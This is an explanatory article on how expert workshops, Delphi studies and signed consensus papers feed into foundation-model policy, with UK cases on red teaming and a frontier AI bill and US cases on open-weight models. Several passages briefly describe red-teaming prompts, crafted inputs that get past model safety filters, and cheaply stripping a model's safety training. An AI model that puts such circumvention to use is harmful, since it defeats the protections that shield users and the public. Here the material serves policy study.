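# Foundation model governance workshops: how expert judgement is used to test policy proposals before governments decide

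## What an expert workshop on AI policy is and how it works

An expert workshop on AI policy is a meeting, or an organised written exchange, in which invited specialists judge a possible rule for artificial intelligence before a government decides on it. The convener, usually a research institute, a university group or a government office, frames the question, invites the experts and writes up the result. The experts, known as the panel, examine a candidate proposal, which is a measure under consideration that no government has yet adopted.

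Since 2023, many of these workshops have dealt with foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. EU law calls them general-purpose AI models. *Foundation Model Convening* (Menaster, 2024) summarises a three-day meeting held in November 2023 by RAND, an American research institute, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It attributes both the benefits and the dangers of these models to their competence across many domains. A model that helps a school teach may also help someone design a chemical weapon or run a disinformation campaign. A rule written for the model affects all of those uses, and no single profession knows enough to judge it.

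Governments turn to experts largely because better evidence does not exist yet. No country has a decade of experience with foundation model rules to compare with a neighbour's. Waiting for such data has drawbacks, which Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing rapid technological change* with two ideas from the study of technology. Laws take years to enact while the technology moves on (the "pacing problem"), and people can hardly foresee a technology's risks until it is in wide use, when it is hard to regulate (the "Collingridge dilemma"). Officials in environmental health have long faced a similar gap in evidence. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) describe expert judgement in that field as a temporary summary of limited knowledge, good enough for provisional policy until research catches up.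 They also warn that experts cannot supply knowledge that nobody has, which is just as true of AI. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* that early assessment lets officials sort through options before they pay for expensive evaluations such as randomised trials, although they want lay people involved as well as experts.

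The technique is generally called expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking experts for their judgements and recording or combining them. Some workshops are so loosely organised that they barely meet this definition.

A workshop differs from a public consultation, a standing advisory body and an opinion survey, which governments also use. In a public consultation, the government publishes a text and anyone may reply, whereas a workshop's convener chooses the participants. A standing advisory body has a mandate and members who serve for a term and advise on many questions, while a workshop panel usually comes together for one. An opinion survey samples a population and records each person's answer once, but a workshop panel is not a statistical sample, and its members normally hear one another's reasons. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), a handbook on surveys that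 run over several rounds, illustrates this last difference with budgets. In a poll, each department would project only its own budget, while in a Delphi exercise each would project every department's budget and then a total that the organisation could afford.

### Delphi, and the case against open debate

Much of this practice goes back to RAND in the early 1950s. In a study for the US Air Force, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to think as a Soviet planner would, pick American industrial targets and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, and further questionnaires narrowed them to between 167 and 360. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and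 Helmer, 1963) gives the purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. Linstone and Turoff note that the alternative, a computer model, would have strained the machines of the day, and that guesses about Soviet policy would have dominated its results anyway. In 1964 Helmer and T. J. Gordon took the Delphi method outside defence with a long-range forecast on subjects such as automation and population control, in which panel members named the year by which a development had a 50 per cent chance of happening.

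A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which experts answer separately, see feedback on the group's answers and may revise their own. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes three features of the method: anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical group response in place of an agreed statement. The first questionnaire typically asks for numbers. The organisers send back the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the range that holds the middle half of the answers). Anyone whose answer remains well outside that range has to give reasons, which the organisers circulate with counter-arguments before the next estimate.

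Dalkey designed this procedure to avoid the problems of committees. The person who talks most tends to sway a committee, and he found no link in the research between how much people talk and how competent they are. Irrelevant talk also distracts from the issue, and group pressure pushes people to compromise. Murray Turoff, a systems analyst who had worked in the Executive Office of the President, added that people hesitate to contradict a superior, wait to see where the majority is heading, and are reluctant to give up a position they have taken in public.

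RAND tested this comparison in ten experiments, which Dalkey (1969) reported in *The Delphi Method*. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 responses to some 350 almanac questions whose answers the experimenters could look up. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate. It is less clear how much the feedback itself contributed. In an earlier experiment that Dalkey described in 1967, 11 people who answered the same questions twice without feedback converged about as much as the 23 who received it, and were about as accurate. Perhaps much of the effect comes from thinking about the questions a second time. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

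Unlike an almanac question, "should the state require this?" has no right answer, so Turoff designed a different kind of Delphi study for policy questions. The Policy Delphi, which he introduced in 1969 and described in print in 1970, is meant to map disagreement over policy options instead of producing consensus. On a policy issue, he wrote in the 1975 handbook, there are no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". A specialist can estimate one effect of an option but cannot settle which option is right. The organiser therefore recruits people who are likely to disagree, and the study succeeds if it records their reasons, even if they still disagree at the end. Turoff saw the exercise as preparation for a committee, which would then formulate the policy. Whether governments would use such material was an open question from the start. In 1967, Dalkey knew of no case in which anyone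 had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision.

### From the question to the published result

A convener has six tasks, each involving a choice that can change the result. Research gives little guidance on how to choose. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which combined a methods review with controlled experiments, found a lack of empirical support for recommendations on almost every design choice.

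The convener first decides exactly which proposal the experts will assess and what question they will answer. If the proposal is vague, two experts who both approve of it may have different laws in mind. Wording matters too, and Knol and colleagues cite evidence that slight rephrasing can shift responses by 4 to 15 per cent. But a convener can also specify too much. Linstone and Turoff write that one common reason Delphi studies fail is that organisers impose their own view of the problem and leave no room for other views. For example, a panel asked only how a rule should work has no chance to say that there should be no rule.

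The organisers then choose the panel. Practitioners cited by Knol and colleagues recommend at least six experts and see diminishing returns beyond 12, but in Dalkey's student data the average error was still falling at groups of 29, the largest he had. The choice of experts probably matters more than their number. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, concluded that the combination and type of experts had "most certainly" affected the outcome. A study of ultrafine air pollution offers one safeguard. Its organisers searched the literature for scientists with at least two papers on the subject, asked them for nominations, invited the people nominated most often, and allowed only one expert per organisation. This would only partly solve the problem for AI policy, because many of the people who know the models best work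 for the companies that a rule would bind, and peer nomination can produce a panel drawn from one school of thought.

Before the session, the panel receives a briefing on the problem, the conditions to take as given, and the main literature. The briefing risks anchoring panellists, who may start from the first figure they see and adjust it too little. If it quotes a single estimate of what a rule would cost, their answers may well cluster around that estimate. Turoff advised having at least two professionals on the organising team so that one could check the other, and wanted the one who knew the subject to have no prior commitment to a side.

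How the convener collects judgements determines what kind of answer the workshop can produce. The simplest method is open discussion. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks from AI* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop of this kind, with a plenary and smaller breakout groups. Discussion can raise objections that the convener had not thought of, but it is a poor way to learn how many people share them.

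Ratings let organisers count how many experts hold each view. Turoff wanted separate scores for desirability (whether the measure would be good) and feasibility (whether a government could adopt it and make it work), because many options score well on one and badly on the other. A single score for "support" hides that difference. His four-point scales had no neutral middle, since he thought a neutral vote added little to a policy debate, but he always let people enter "no judgment". The flame-retardant panel was not given this option, and its members complained that having low confidence in an answer is different from having no expertise on the question.

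The convener can use conditional forecasts to ask experts about the effect of a policy. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome on the assumption that a given policy is, or is not, adopted. The expert gives two probabilities, P(harm | policy) and P(harm | no policy), and the difference between them is the effect the expert expects the policy to have, provided that everything else stays the same. Other conditions may differ, however. A government might adopt a strict rule only after a serious accident, and an expert who imagines that situation will give a higher probability of harm for reasons unrelated to the rule. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used paired questions of this sort in a Delphi study with 272 experts and 24 AI risks. With no additional AI-specific mitigations, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least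 a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, five risks stayed above 10 per cent. The second scenario covered mitigations as a group, so the results cannot be used to estimate the effect of any one rule.

The remaining method is to simulate decisions. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator guides participants as they play decision-makers in an unfolding crisis. Helmer argued for something similar in a 1967 passage quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, because a specialist who has to play against an intelligent opponent must consider matters that a narrow specialty would normally leave out. A policy stress test involves less role-play. The panel checks how a proposal would perform in several different futures and looks for those in which it would fail. In both methods, the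 convener writes the scenarios, so a proposal can look sound because the scenario in which it would fail was left out.

Next the convener combines the answers. Suppose seven experts put the chance of some harm at 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 20 and 70 per cent. The median is 10, the interquartile range runs from 5 to 20, and the mean is about 19 because of the one very high answer. If the government has said that it will act above 15 per cent, it would act on the mean but not on the median. A vote on whether the chance exceeds 15 per cent would fail by four to three. Dalkey preferred the median, which is always at least as close to the true value as half of the individual answers are. For rare disasters, though, the lone expert at 70 per cent may be the one whose reasons the government most needs to read. A narrative summary can keep those reasons, but the convener then has to decide which remarks count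 as findings.

The last step is publication. Many workshops run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of any other participant. This lets an official or a company employee speak without having the remark attributed to them in the press. Everyone in the room still knows who is talking, so the rule does not reduce the influence of a dominant speaker or a watching superior, which Delphi's anonymity addressed. Readers also cannot tell whether an objection to a proposal came from a firm that would lose money under it. Saeri and colleagues kept individual answers anonymous but named most of the panel as co-authors and released the data.

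### One proposal, six questions

A proposed law might require third-party audits, meaning that a developer must have an outside body examine a foundation model and report to a regulator before the model is released. A convener could put this proposal to the same panel in any of the following ways.

| Method | Question to the panel | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | What would an auditor need to see, and what could go wrong? | A list of conditions and objections |
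| Delphi study | In what year will there be enough qualified auditors to examine every new model? | A median year and a range, after several rounds |
| Policy Delphi | How desirable is the audit law, how feasible is it, and why? | Two sets of ratings, with the arguments behind the split |
| Conditional forecast | How likely is an AI accident costing over $1 billion by 2032 if the law takes effect in 2028? And if there is no such law? | Two probabilities |
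| Policy stress test | Does the law still work if developers update their models every week? If the leading models come from abroad? | The futures in which the law fails |
| Tabletop exercise | An auditor reports a grave flaw the day before release and the developer disputes it. What does the minister do? | A decision, and the gaps in authority that it exposes |

One expert could consistently rate the law very desirable, call it unfeasible before 2030 because there are too few auditors, and expect it to lower the chance of a large accident only from 6 per cent to 5. The headline "experts back mandatory audits" would reflect the first answer but mislead readers about the other two. The best question to ask depends on what the government is unsure of. If a ministry has already settled on audits and is debating how soon to start them, another desirability score would help it little, but it would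 gain a good deal from an estimate of when enough auditors will be available.

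## United Kingdom: workshops on red teaming in 2023 and on a planned frontier AI bill in 2024

In the autumn of 2023, the British government was looking for ways to identify the risks of foundation models as it prepared to host the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. One proposal was red teaming, a structured attempt to find a system's failures by attacking or misusing it. On 12 September, RAND Europe, the European arm of the American institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, held an online workshop on red teaming to inform the government's thinking. In 2024, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, brought experts together to discuss a planned law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both groups wrote up their discussions as prose.

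### Why red teaming was a candidate

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term to military and cybersecurity practice, where teams looked for problems in "a plan, organization, or technical system". Testers of language models work differently. They may receive a list of things the model must not do and then try one prompt after another until it does one of them, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A week before the summit, for example, Britain's Royal Society and the organisation Humane Intelligence asked 40 postgraduate students of health and climate to look for vulnerabilities in language models. The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* (2024) summarises the event.

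Red teaming appealed to governments partly because companies already used it. *What is red teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes a case study of Microsoft's work on its chatbot Bing Chat. In CSET's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (August 2023), workshop participants listed collaborative red teaming among the measures that could reduce mistrust over foundation models. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 mentioned red teaming eight times, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

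### What the September workshop concluded

The participants came from government, companies, the legal profession, universities, public research organisations, charities and other non-governmental organisations. On 31 October, Hicks and colleagues published a summary of the participants' views "to stimulate further debate and thinking".

Participants found that people in AI use the term "red teaming" loosely. They first wanted a shared taxonomy, and norms on whom to involve, how to run an exercise and how to share its findings. As loosely used, the term could mean either forty students typing prompts for a day or security engineers spending three months on one model. If a law required red teaming without specifying what it involves, a developer could comply by running the cheaper exercise. The American order defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort", which could cover both.

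Workshop participants judged red teaming useful for medium-term risks and for assessing known ones, but weak at identifying unknown or chronic risks. This is probably due largely to how red teaming is done. Testers who start from a list of forbidden outputs will rarely find a danger that isn't on it. A chronic harm, such as a slow decline in pupils' ability to write, builds up over many ordinary uses, so no single prompt will reveal it. The finding was awkward for the proposal because the workshop was about how to identify "new and emerging" risks.

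*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) attributes part of the weakness to timing. Red teaming began as a way to challenge assumptions before an organisation approved a project, but many AI companies use it to test what they have already built. Starting earlier might reveal more surprises, although someone would still have to watch for chronic harms after release.

Participants also wanted red teams with diverse perspectives and a deep understanding of the risk, the field and the likely adversary. A climate student who can catch a false statement about sea levels may well fail to recognise a workable recipe for a nerve agent.

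Their most important conclusions were about law. They described red teaming as one tool for identifying and managing risks, not a governance mechanism in itself. A test produces a list of flaws, but somebody still has to decide which are serious, who must fix them and whether the company may release the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a longer cycle in which red-team results guide larger measurements, then mitigations, then repeat evaluations. A developer that runs the whole cycle also makes all of those decisions.

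Participants said that any government mandate on risk management should focus on holistic approaches and risk-management frameworks rather than on a specific method. However, this broader duty could turn out to be weaker than a specific one, because an inspector can easily check whether a company held a red-teaming exercise but will struggle to prove that it fails to manage risk "holistically".

### Influence or agreement?

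The timing suggests that the written report had little influence. The government published its discussion paper for the summit on 25 October. The next day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech about the summit and a new AI Safety Institute, which Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) discusses. Hicks and colleagues' report appeared five days later, so if the workshop influenced the discussion paper or the speech, it did so through the officials who attended or through private briefings.

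For the discussion paper, the government credits other people. The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) names eight members of an expert panel that reviewed the text, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. That is a documented role, though a limited one, since the government states that the paper "does not represent government policy". (It later added an annex of AI scenarios for 2030.)

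The new institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the workshop both used the term "sociotechnical", which was common enough in the field that they could have adopted it independently. *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the institute's plan to develop the "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding AI risks. The workshop had stressed the "socio-technical" side of red teaming, meaning who does it and in what context.

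AISI has grown into a large testing organisation, with over a hundred technical experts according to the AI minister (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*), but it still has no power to act on what it finds. For instance, it found that two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*), but no statute lets it hold back a model because of such a result. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt deployment. The committee noted that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments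 differ.

This is close to what the 2023 participants meant when they said that red teaming is not a governance mechanism. It suggests that they were right, but it does not show that ministers listened to them. The government has also never made red teaming compulsory, but its reasons differ from the participants'. They wanted any mandate to cover more than one method. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC in December 2026 that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty at all.

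A decision-maker naming a source would be stronger evidence of influence. In Parliament on 30 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Burnham's four new principles for AI "echo a lot of the principles" in the committee's report of 12 days earlier. Burnham replied that his intervention had come from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and from AISI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This reply documents AISI's influence. The evidence Byrne gave for the committee's influence was only a resemblance, and the evidence for the 2023 workshop's influence is a resemblance and the attendance of officials.

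### The Oxford convening on the frontier AI bill

The experts convened by Oxford in 2024 had a more definite target, a planned frontier AI bill. Labour's manifesto had promised legislation covering the handful of firms racing to build frontier models, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. On 26 July 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new government remained committed to AI legislation, in a statement quoted in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025).

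*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's discussion of how a British law could reach the companies that build frontier models. These companies are scattered around the world, and both the models and their effects cross borders easily. The group looked at six means of international regulation, each with benefits and drawbacks.

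The most direct approach is to regulate foreign companies. The paper accepts that some regulation of this kind is probably necessary but warns against asserting British power too far outside Britain. A law can also work indirectly through a "London Effect", in which rules made for Britain shape what companies do elsewhere. A developer might find it cheaper to follow British safety rules everywhere than to keep a separate version of its model for Britain. Other governments might also copy a law that works well.

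One option between these approaches is a network of evaluators and regulators in several countries who accept one another's safety assurances. Britain cannot create such a network alone, so Caputo and colleagues recommend a bill that would let it rely on credible foreign assurances where possible and keep a direct power for emergencies. The power would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. For example, if an American body had tested a Californian model and vouched for it, Britain would normally accept that assurance. If it then became clear that the model could help people shut down British hospitals, the government could act against the developer directly.

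The other recommendations concern who bears the burden of regulation. According to the paper, much of Britain's economic advantage will probably come from specialised AI and from using existing models, so rules for frontier AI would fall mainly on large international companies. Smaller British firms could build on those companies' models without having to worry about safety risks. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate in this way because it is difficult to attribute a later harm to the original provider. The paper proposes offering these developers free evaluations and safety certification as an incentive. It also proposes making AISI an arm's-length body, which operates at some distance from ministers, so that it could keep working cooperatively with companies.

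Caputo and colleagues treat the choice of an enforcer as a key question for lawmakers, but one outside the scope of their paper. A parallel report from the Tony Blair Institute, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, goes a little further by recording a debate over whether to create a frontier regulator soon or leave it to a separate bill, perhaps with interim powers for ministers. Both reports present AISI's independence as valuable, but Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford initiative, co-wrote both, so they are not two separate endorsements (Oxford Internet Institute, *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*).

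The question that the conveners asked the Oxford group also limits how much a government can learn from the group's advice to "act now". They asked how to shape the bill to meet the government's own goals of effective regulation that was narrow and pro-innovation, so an expert who thought Britain should have no such bill had little reason to accept the invitation.

### What happened to the bill

By December 2026 the government had still not introduced the bill. Ministers had first planned a narrow bill on large language models. In 2025 they delayed it by at least a year in favour of a broader one that would also deal with copyright, according to Tech Monitor, citing the *Guardian*. In December 2025 the technology secretary told MPs that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the next session either (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). The King's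 Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill (IAPP, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

The reasoning had changed too. The Oxford paper proposed regulating the frontier companies so that others could use their models safely. In January 2026, Narayan (2026) said in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that most AI should be regulated at "the point of use", where rules on matters such as data protection and equality already apply.

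Pressure for a law grew again in the autumn. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government turned to a bill already before Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI risks, including through the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that a new clause in the bill would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

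This looks much like the power over foreign companies that the Oxford paper had recommended, and if Parliament passes it, another law will in effect contain part of the frontier bill. A simpler explanation for the resemblance than the paper's influence is that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so anyone drafting a British rule soon has to consider foreign companies.

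The government's main effort is now international. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement on AI safety, but announces no frontier AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a domestic law would come after international agreement. The Oxford paper had described domestic law as a way to shape what happens abroad.

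On 6 December Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law altogether. He argued that no country could pass one on its own and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried. Constantin reports that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. Byrne countered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

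The London Effect depends on whether companies would rather follow British rules than give up British customers. An expert panel could have estimated how likely each leading developer was to withhold a model under a given rule. Such an estimate would have been directly relevant to the objection that Reynolds raised two years later.

### What a discussion summary can and cannot show

A written-up discussion can support some claims without recording how many participants agreed. If two specialists in the same room use "red teaming" for different activities, the field has no shared definition, whatever the majority thinks. If a lawyer notices that a draft clause would not apply to a foreign company, officials can check that gap for themselves. Prose also preserves conditions that a rating would lose. A score of three out of four for red teaming would leave out the finding that it suits known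 risks but not unknown ones.

The weight of other claims depends on how many people hold them and who those people are. One example is the advice that no specific method should be the focal point of a mandate. At a workshop of 30 people, a note-taker could honestly record that advice in the same words whether 26 people agreed with it or four mentioned it and nobody objected. If the report gives no votes and no count of dissent, a minister cannot tell whether the advice was a settled view or a passing remark.

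People who would oppose each other over the bill can also agree with the same sentence for opposite reasons. A company lawyer might oppose a red-teaming mandate because they want no mandate at all, while a safety researcher might oppose it because it would be too weak.

Another problem is that the people who choose which remarks count as findings often have their own views on the subject. The Oxford paper presents its points as the core takeaways from the convening and phrases most of them as advice to the government. Some participants may have doubted the London Effect without the paper recording it.

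A convener could remove much of this uncertainty in ten minutes by asking everyone to mark each draft conclusion anonymously as "agree", "disagree" or "no judgment", and publishing the totals by sector. A government that is about to legislate has good reason to want to know how many participants disagree, though some conveners would hesitate because opponents of a proposal could quote a close result, such as 17 to 13.

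## United States: meetings on open-weight models before the 2024 federal report

In Britain, open-weight models were one difficulty within a wider bill, but the United States considered separately whether the government should restrict developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks, benefits and possible regulation of models whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, took on the work.

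Publishing weights is hard to undo. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of Mistral, a French company that released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, and removing the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200. But publication also lets academics study models they could not afford to train, and lets a hospital use a model without sending patients' records to the developer.

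Between September 2023 and April 2024, research groups held three meetings that dealt wholly or partly with this decision.

### Princeton and Stanford, September 2023

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models held their workshop a month before the executive order. By then, the EU was considering exemptions for open models in its AI Act, and members of Congress had asked Meta why it had released the weights of its LLaMA model.

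The workshop began with a keynote, followed by panels on principles, practices and policy, each with four speakers. The organisers published a recording, and the time stamps in Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023) run past five hours. Unlike the British workshops, this one has a record of who took which position.

Klyman reports in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* that Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, argued for openness in the keynote. She said that outside scrutiny holds developers to a higher standard and that a larger community improves a technology faster. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, went further and called openness a requirement of responsible development. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models, thought that some developers,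 though not necessarily all, should be fully transparent, because researchers cannot otherwise answer many policy questions.

William Isaac of Google DeepMind described a range of ways to release a model, from publishing everything, which takes away much of the developer's ability to steer the model, to publishing nothing, which leaves the wider community knowing less. He said that releasing highly capable systems is "not costless". Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence named fraud as one danger, though she thought open-source communities had often policed risky practices well.

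Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University saw no guarantee that closed models were more secure than open ones. In his research, carefully written inputs got past models' safety filters. If he is right, a ban on publishing weights would improve safety less than its supporters expect. But a company that runs its own model can watch how people use it. OpenAI later told NTIA that it had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if it had published the weights.

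The policy panel produced the most specific proposals. Peter Cihon of GitHub, a code-sharing platform, suggested tiered requirements for the EU law. All developers of open models would assess risks and provide technical documentation, and only those whose models exceeded some threshold would have further duties. Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor, recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents and measures to encourage audits and red teaming. Mitchell Baker, the head of Mozilla, noted that liability for harm was legally unsettled even in the simpler case of closed-source software.

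Ho also asked whether regulation is necessary given the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. This question later shaped the federal report. Suppose a novice has a 2 per cent chance of carrying out an attack with a search engine, 3 per cent with a closed model and 4 per cent with an open one. The open model's marginal risk is one percentage point compared with the closed model and two compared with the search engine. Counting all four points against the open model would overstate what restricting it could achieve.

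The choice of speakers probably favoured openness. Seven of the 13 came from Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, GitHub and the Open Source Initiative, which publish, host or promote open models or open software. Klyman's recap mentions the push for licensing but describes no speaker arguing for a ban on releasing weights. The workshop is good evidence of the reasons supporters of openness gave and how far they differed, but a poor guide to how experts in general were divided.

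### RAND and Carnegie, November 2023

RAND and the Carnegie Endowment held their meeting on 10–12 November, less than two weeks after the executive order. It had a wider scope, and Menaster lists its topics as model cybersecurity, developers' ethical norms, international governance, legal liability, threat assessment, and reporting and other ways of sharing information. The proceedings present views from industry, universities and think tanks, and are meant to inform government among other readers. They appeared on 26 March 2024, a month after NTIA formally asked for public comments.

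Although the meeting was about foundation models in general, several of these topics bear on open weights, including cybersecurity and liability. If thieves copy a closed model's weights and post them online, the result is much the same as if the developer had published them. Weights can also spread without a theft from the developer. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers on request, and in March 2023 a copy appeared online for anyone to download. A rule against publication would therefore protect the public only if developers could also keep their weights secure. Liability is relevant because it is hard to trace a later harm to the original developer.

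### Bellagio, April 2024

Carnegie then held a meeting of its own in late April 2024 at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. Participants spent several days in structured discussions and signed a joint paper. The 18 signatories, none of whom worked for a government, included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face, as well as academics, researchers from think tanks and non-profits, and Janet Napolitano, a former secretary of homeland security. Four were from Carnegie, including its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later co-led California's working group on frontier AI.

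*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) lists seven points of "emerging consensus" and 17 open questions. The table pairs each point with an issue that the point leaves unsettled.

| What the signatories agreed | What remained open |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models both have legitimate roles, but a select subset, mainly of future models, could warrant more restricted release | Which models belong to the subset |
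| Openness is a spectrum, and publishing weights is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for its benefits | How much publishing weights matters compared with everything else |
| Publishing weights tends to increase both the good and the harm that a model can do | How often the safety advantages of closed models exist in practice |
| Release decisions should depend on marginal risks and marginal benefits | What to compare a new model with |
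| No compelling evidence exists that a major AI company has released an open model that it clearly shouldn't have | Whether better evaluations can settle such cases |
| Release decisions are value judgements, which developers should reason through, apply consistently and explain | Who should decide, and with what powers |
| Open models are not the same as open-source software | How the two are connected |

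The questions in the paper cover benefits and risks, better data, risk thresholds, domestic institutions and international governance. Some reflect disagreements. For example, some people hope better evaluations will show how close a model is to being dangerous, while others expect the threshold for danger to stay in dispute, so that officials will have to fall back on simpler rules such as precaution. According to the paper, companies could also use the search for better evidence to delay decisions, as happened with tobacco and greenhouse gases.

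Other questions contain proposals. Governments could require developers to buy large amounts of insurance, which would give insurers a reason to supervise the developers. Companies and civil society groups could set up independent foundations to decide the standard for releasing a model. Bateman and colleagues also ask whether governments have the skill to evaluate models themselves, how the public could take part meaningfully, and which rules need international agreement. They present these as options to explore and don't rank them.

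### How a joint text produces agreement

A group that has to sign a document together can deal with a disputed sentence by softening the verb, narrowing the claim, or moving the matter to a list of questions. The Bellagio paper has examples of all three. It states that a subset of models "could pose risks" that warrant restrictions. Its statement about past releases covers only major AI companies and depends on the word "clearly". The issue of who should hold power over releases appears as a question.

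One signatory might want to restrict only models that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, while another might want to restrict every model more capable than today's best. Both could sign the sentence about a select subset, but they would disagree about nearly every release in the following two years, and a regulator would need to know that.

The finished text doesn't show how close any of the 18 came to refusing to sign, which proposals they dropped, or whether one firm's employee asked for a particular qualifier. The process also depends on who attends. Carnegie convened the meeting to identify common ground, and a person who thought that all weights should be free, or that no capable model should be open, would have had trouble signing. The paper's claim that the opposing camps have begun to converge therefore needs other evidence, and Bateman and colleagues offer some,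 such as the growing number of companies that release some models openly and keep others closed.

Still, a signed text shows who agreed to it, which an anonymous summary does not. An employee of Meta, the best-known publisher of open weights, signed a statement that some models could warrant more restrictive release. An employee of Anthropic accepted that open models have a legitimate and lasting role. A minister who is told that no reasonable person in the industry accepts any restriction can point to the Meta employee's signature. The signatures carry limited weight, though, because the paper states that its points are not commitments by the signatories or their organisations.

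The signatories also agreed on a middle course called "precautionary friction". A developer might keep a risky model closed at first and open it gradually, or give outside researchers limited access for a specific purpose. According to the paper, many future frontier models should go through some form of this before their developers publish the weights. This is the closest the paper comes to a policy recommendation, and the signatories did not say whether the law should require the delay.

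### What NTIA recommended

NTIA launched its consultation on 13 December 2023 at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy organisation (transcript in CDT, *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process*, 2024). The agency published a formal request for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published its report on 30 July.

NTIA compared three policies for the government: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting and even promoting openness. It chose monitoring and recommended no restrictions "at this time". It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

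The reasoning depends on marginal risk. Under NTIA's three-part test, a risk from open weights counts only if it is greater than the risk from closed weights, from other technologies and smaller models, and from open models already in circulation. In the earlier example, if another open model already gives the novice a 4 per cent chance, a new model that also gives 4 per cent adds no marginal risk.

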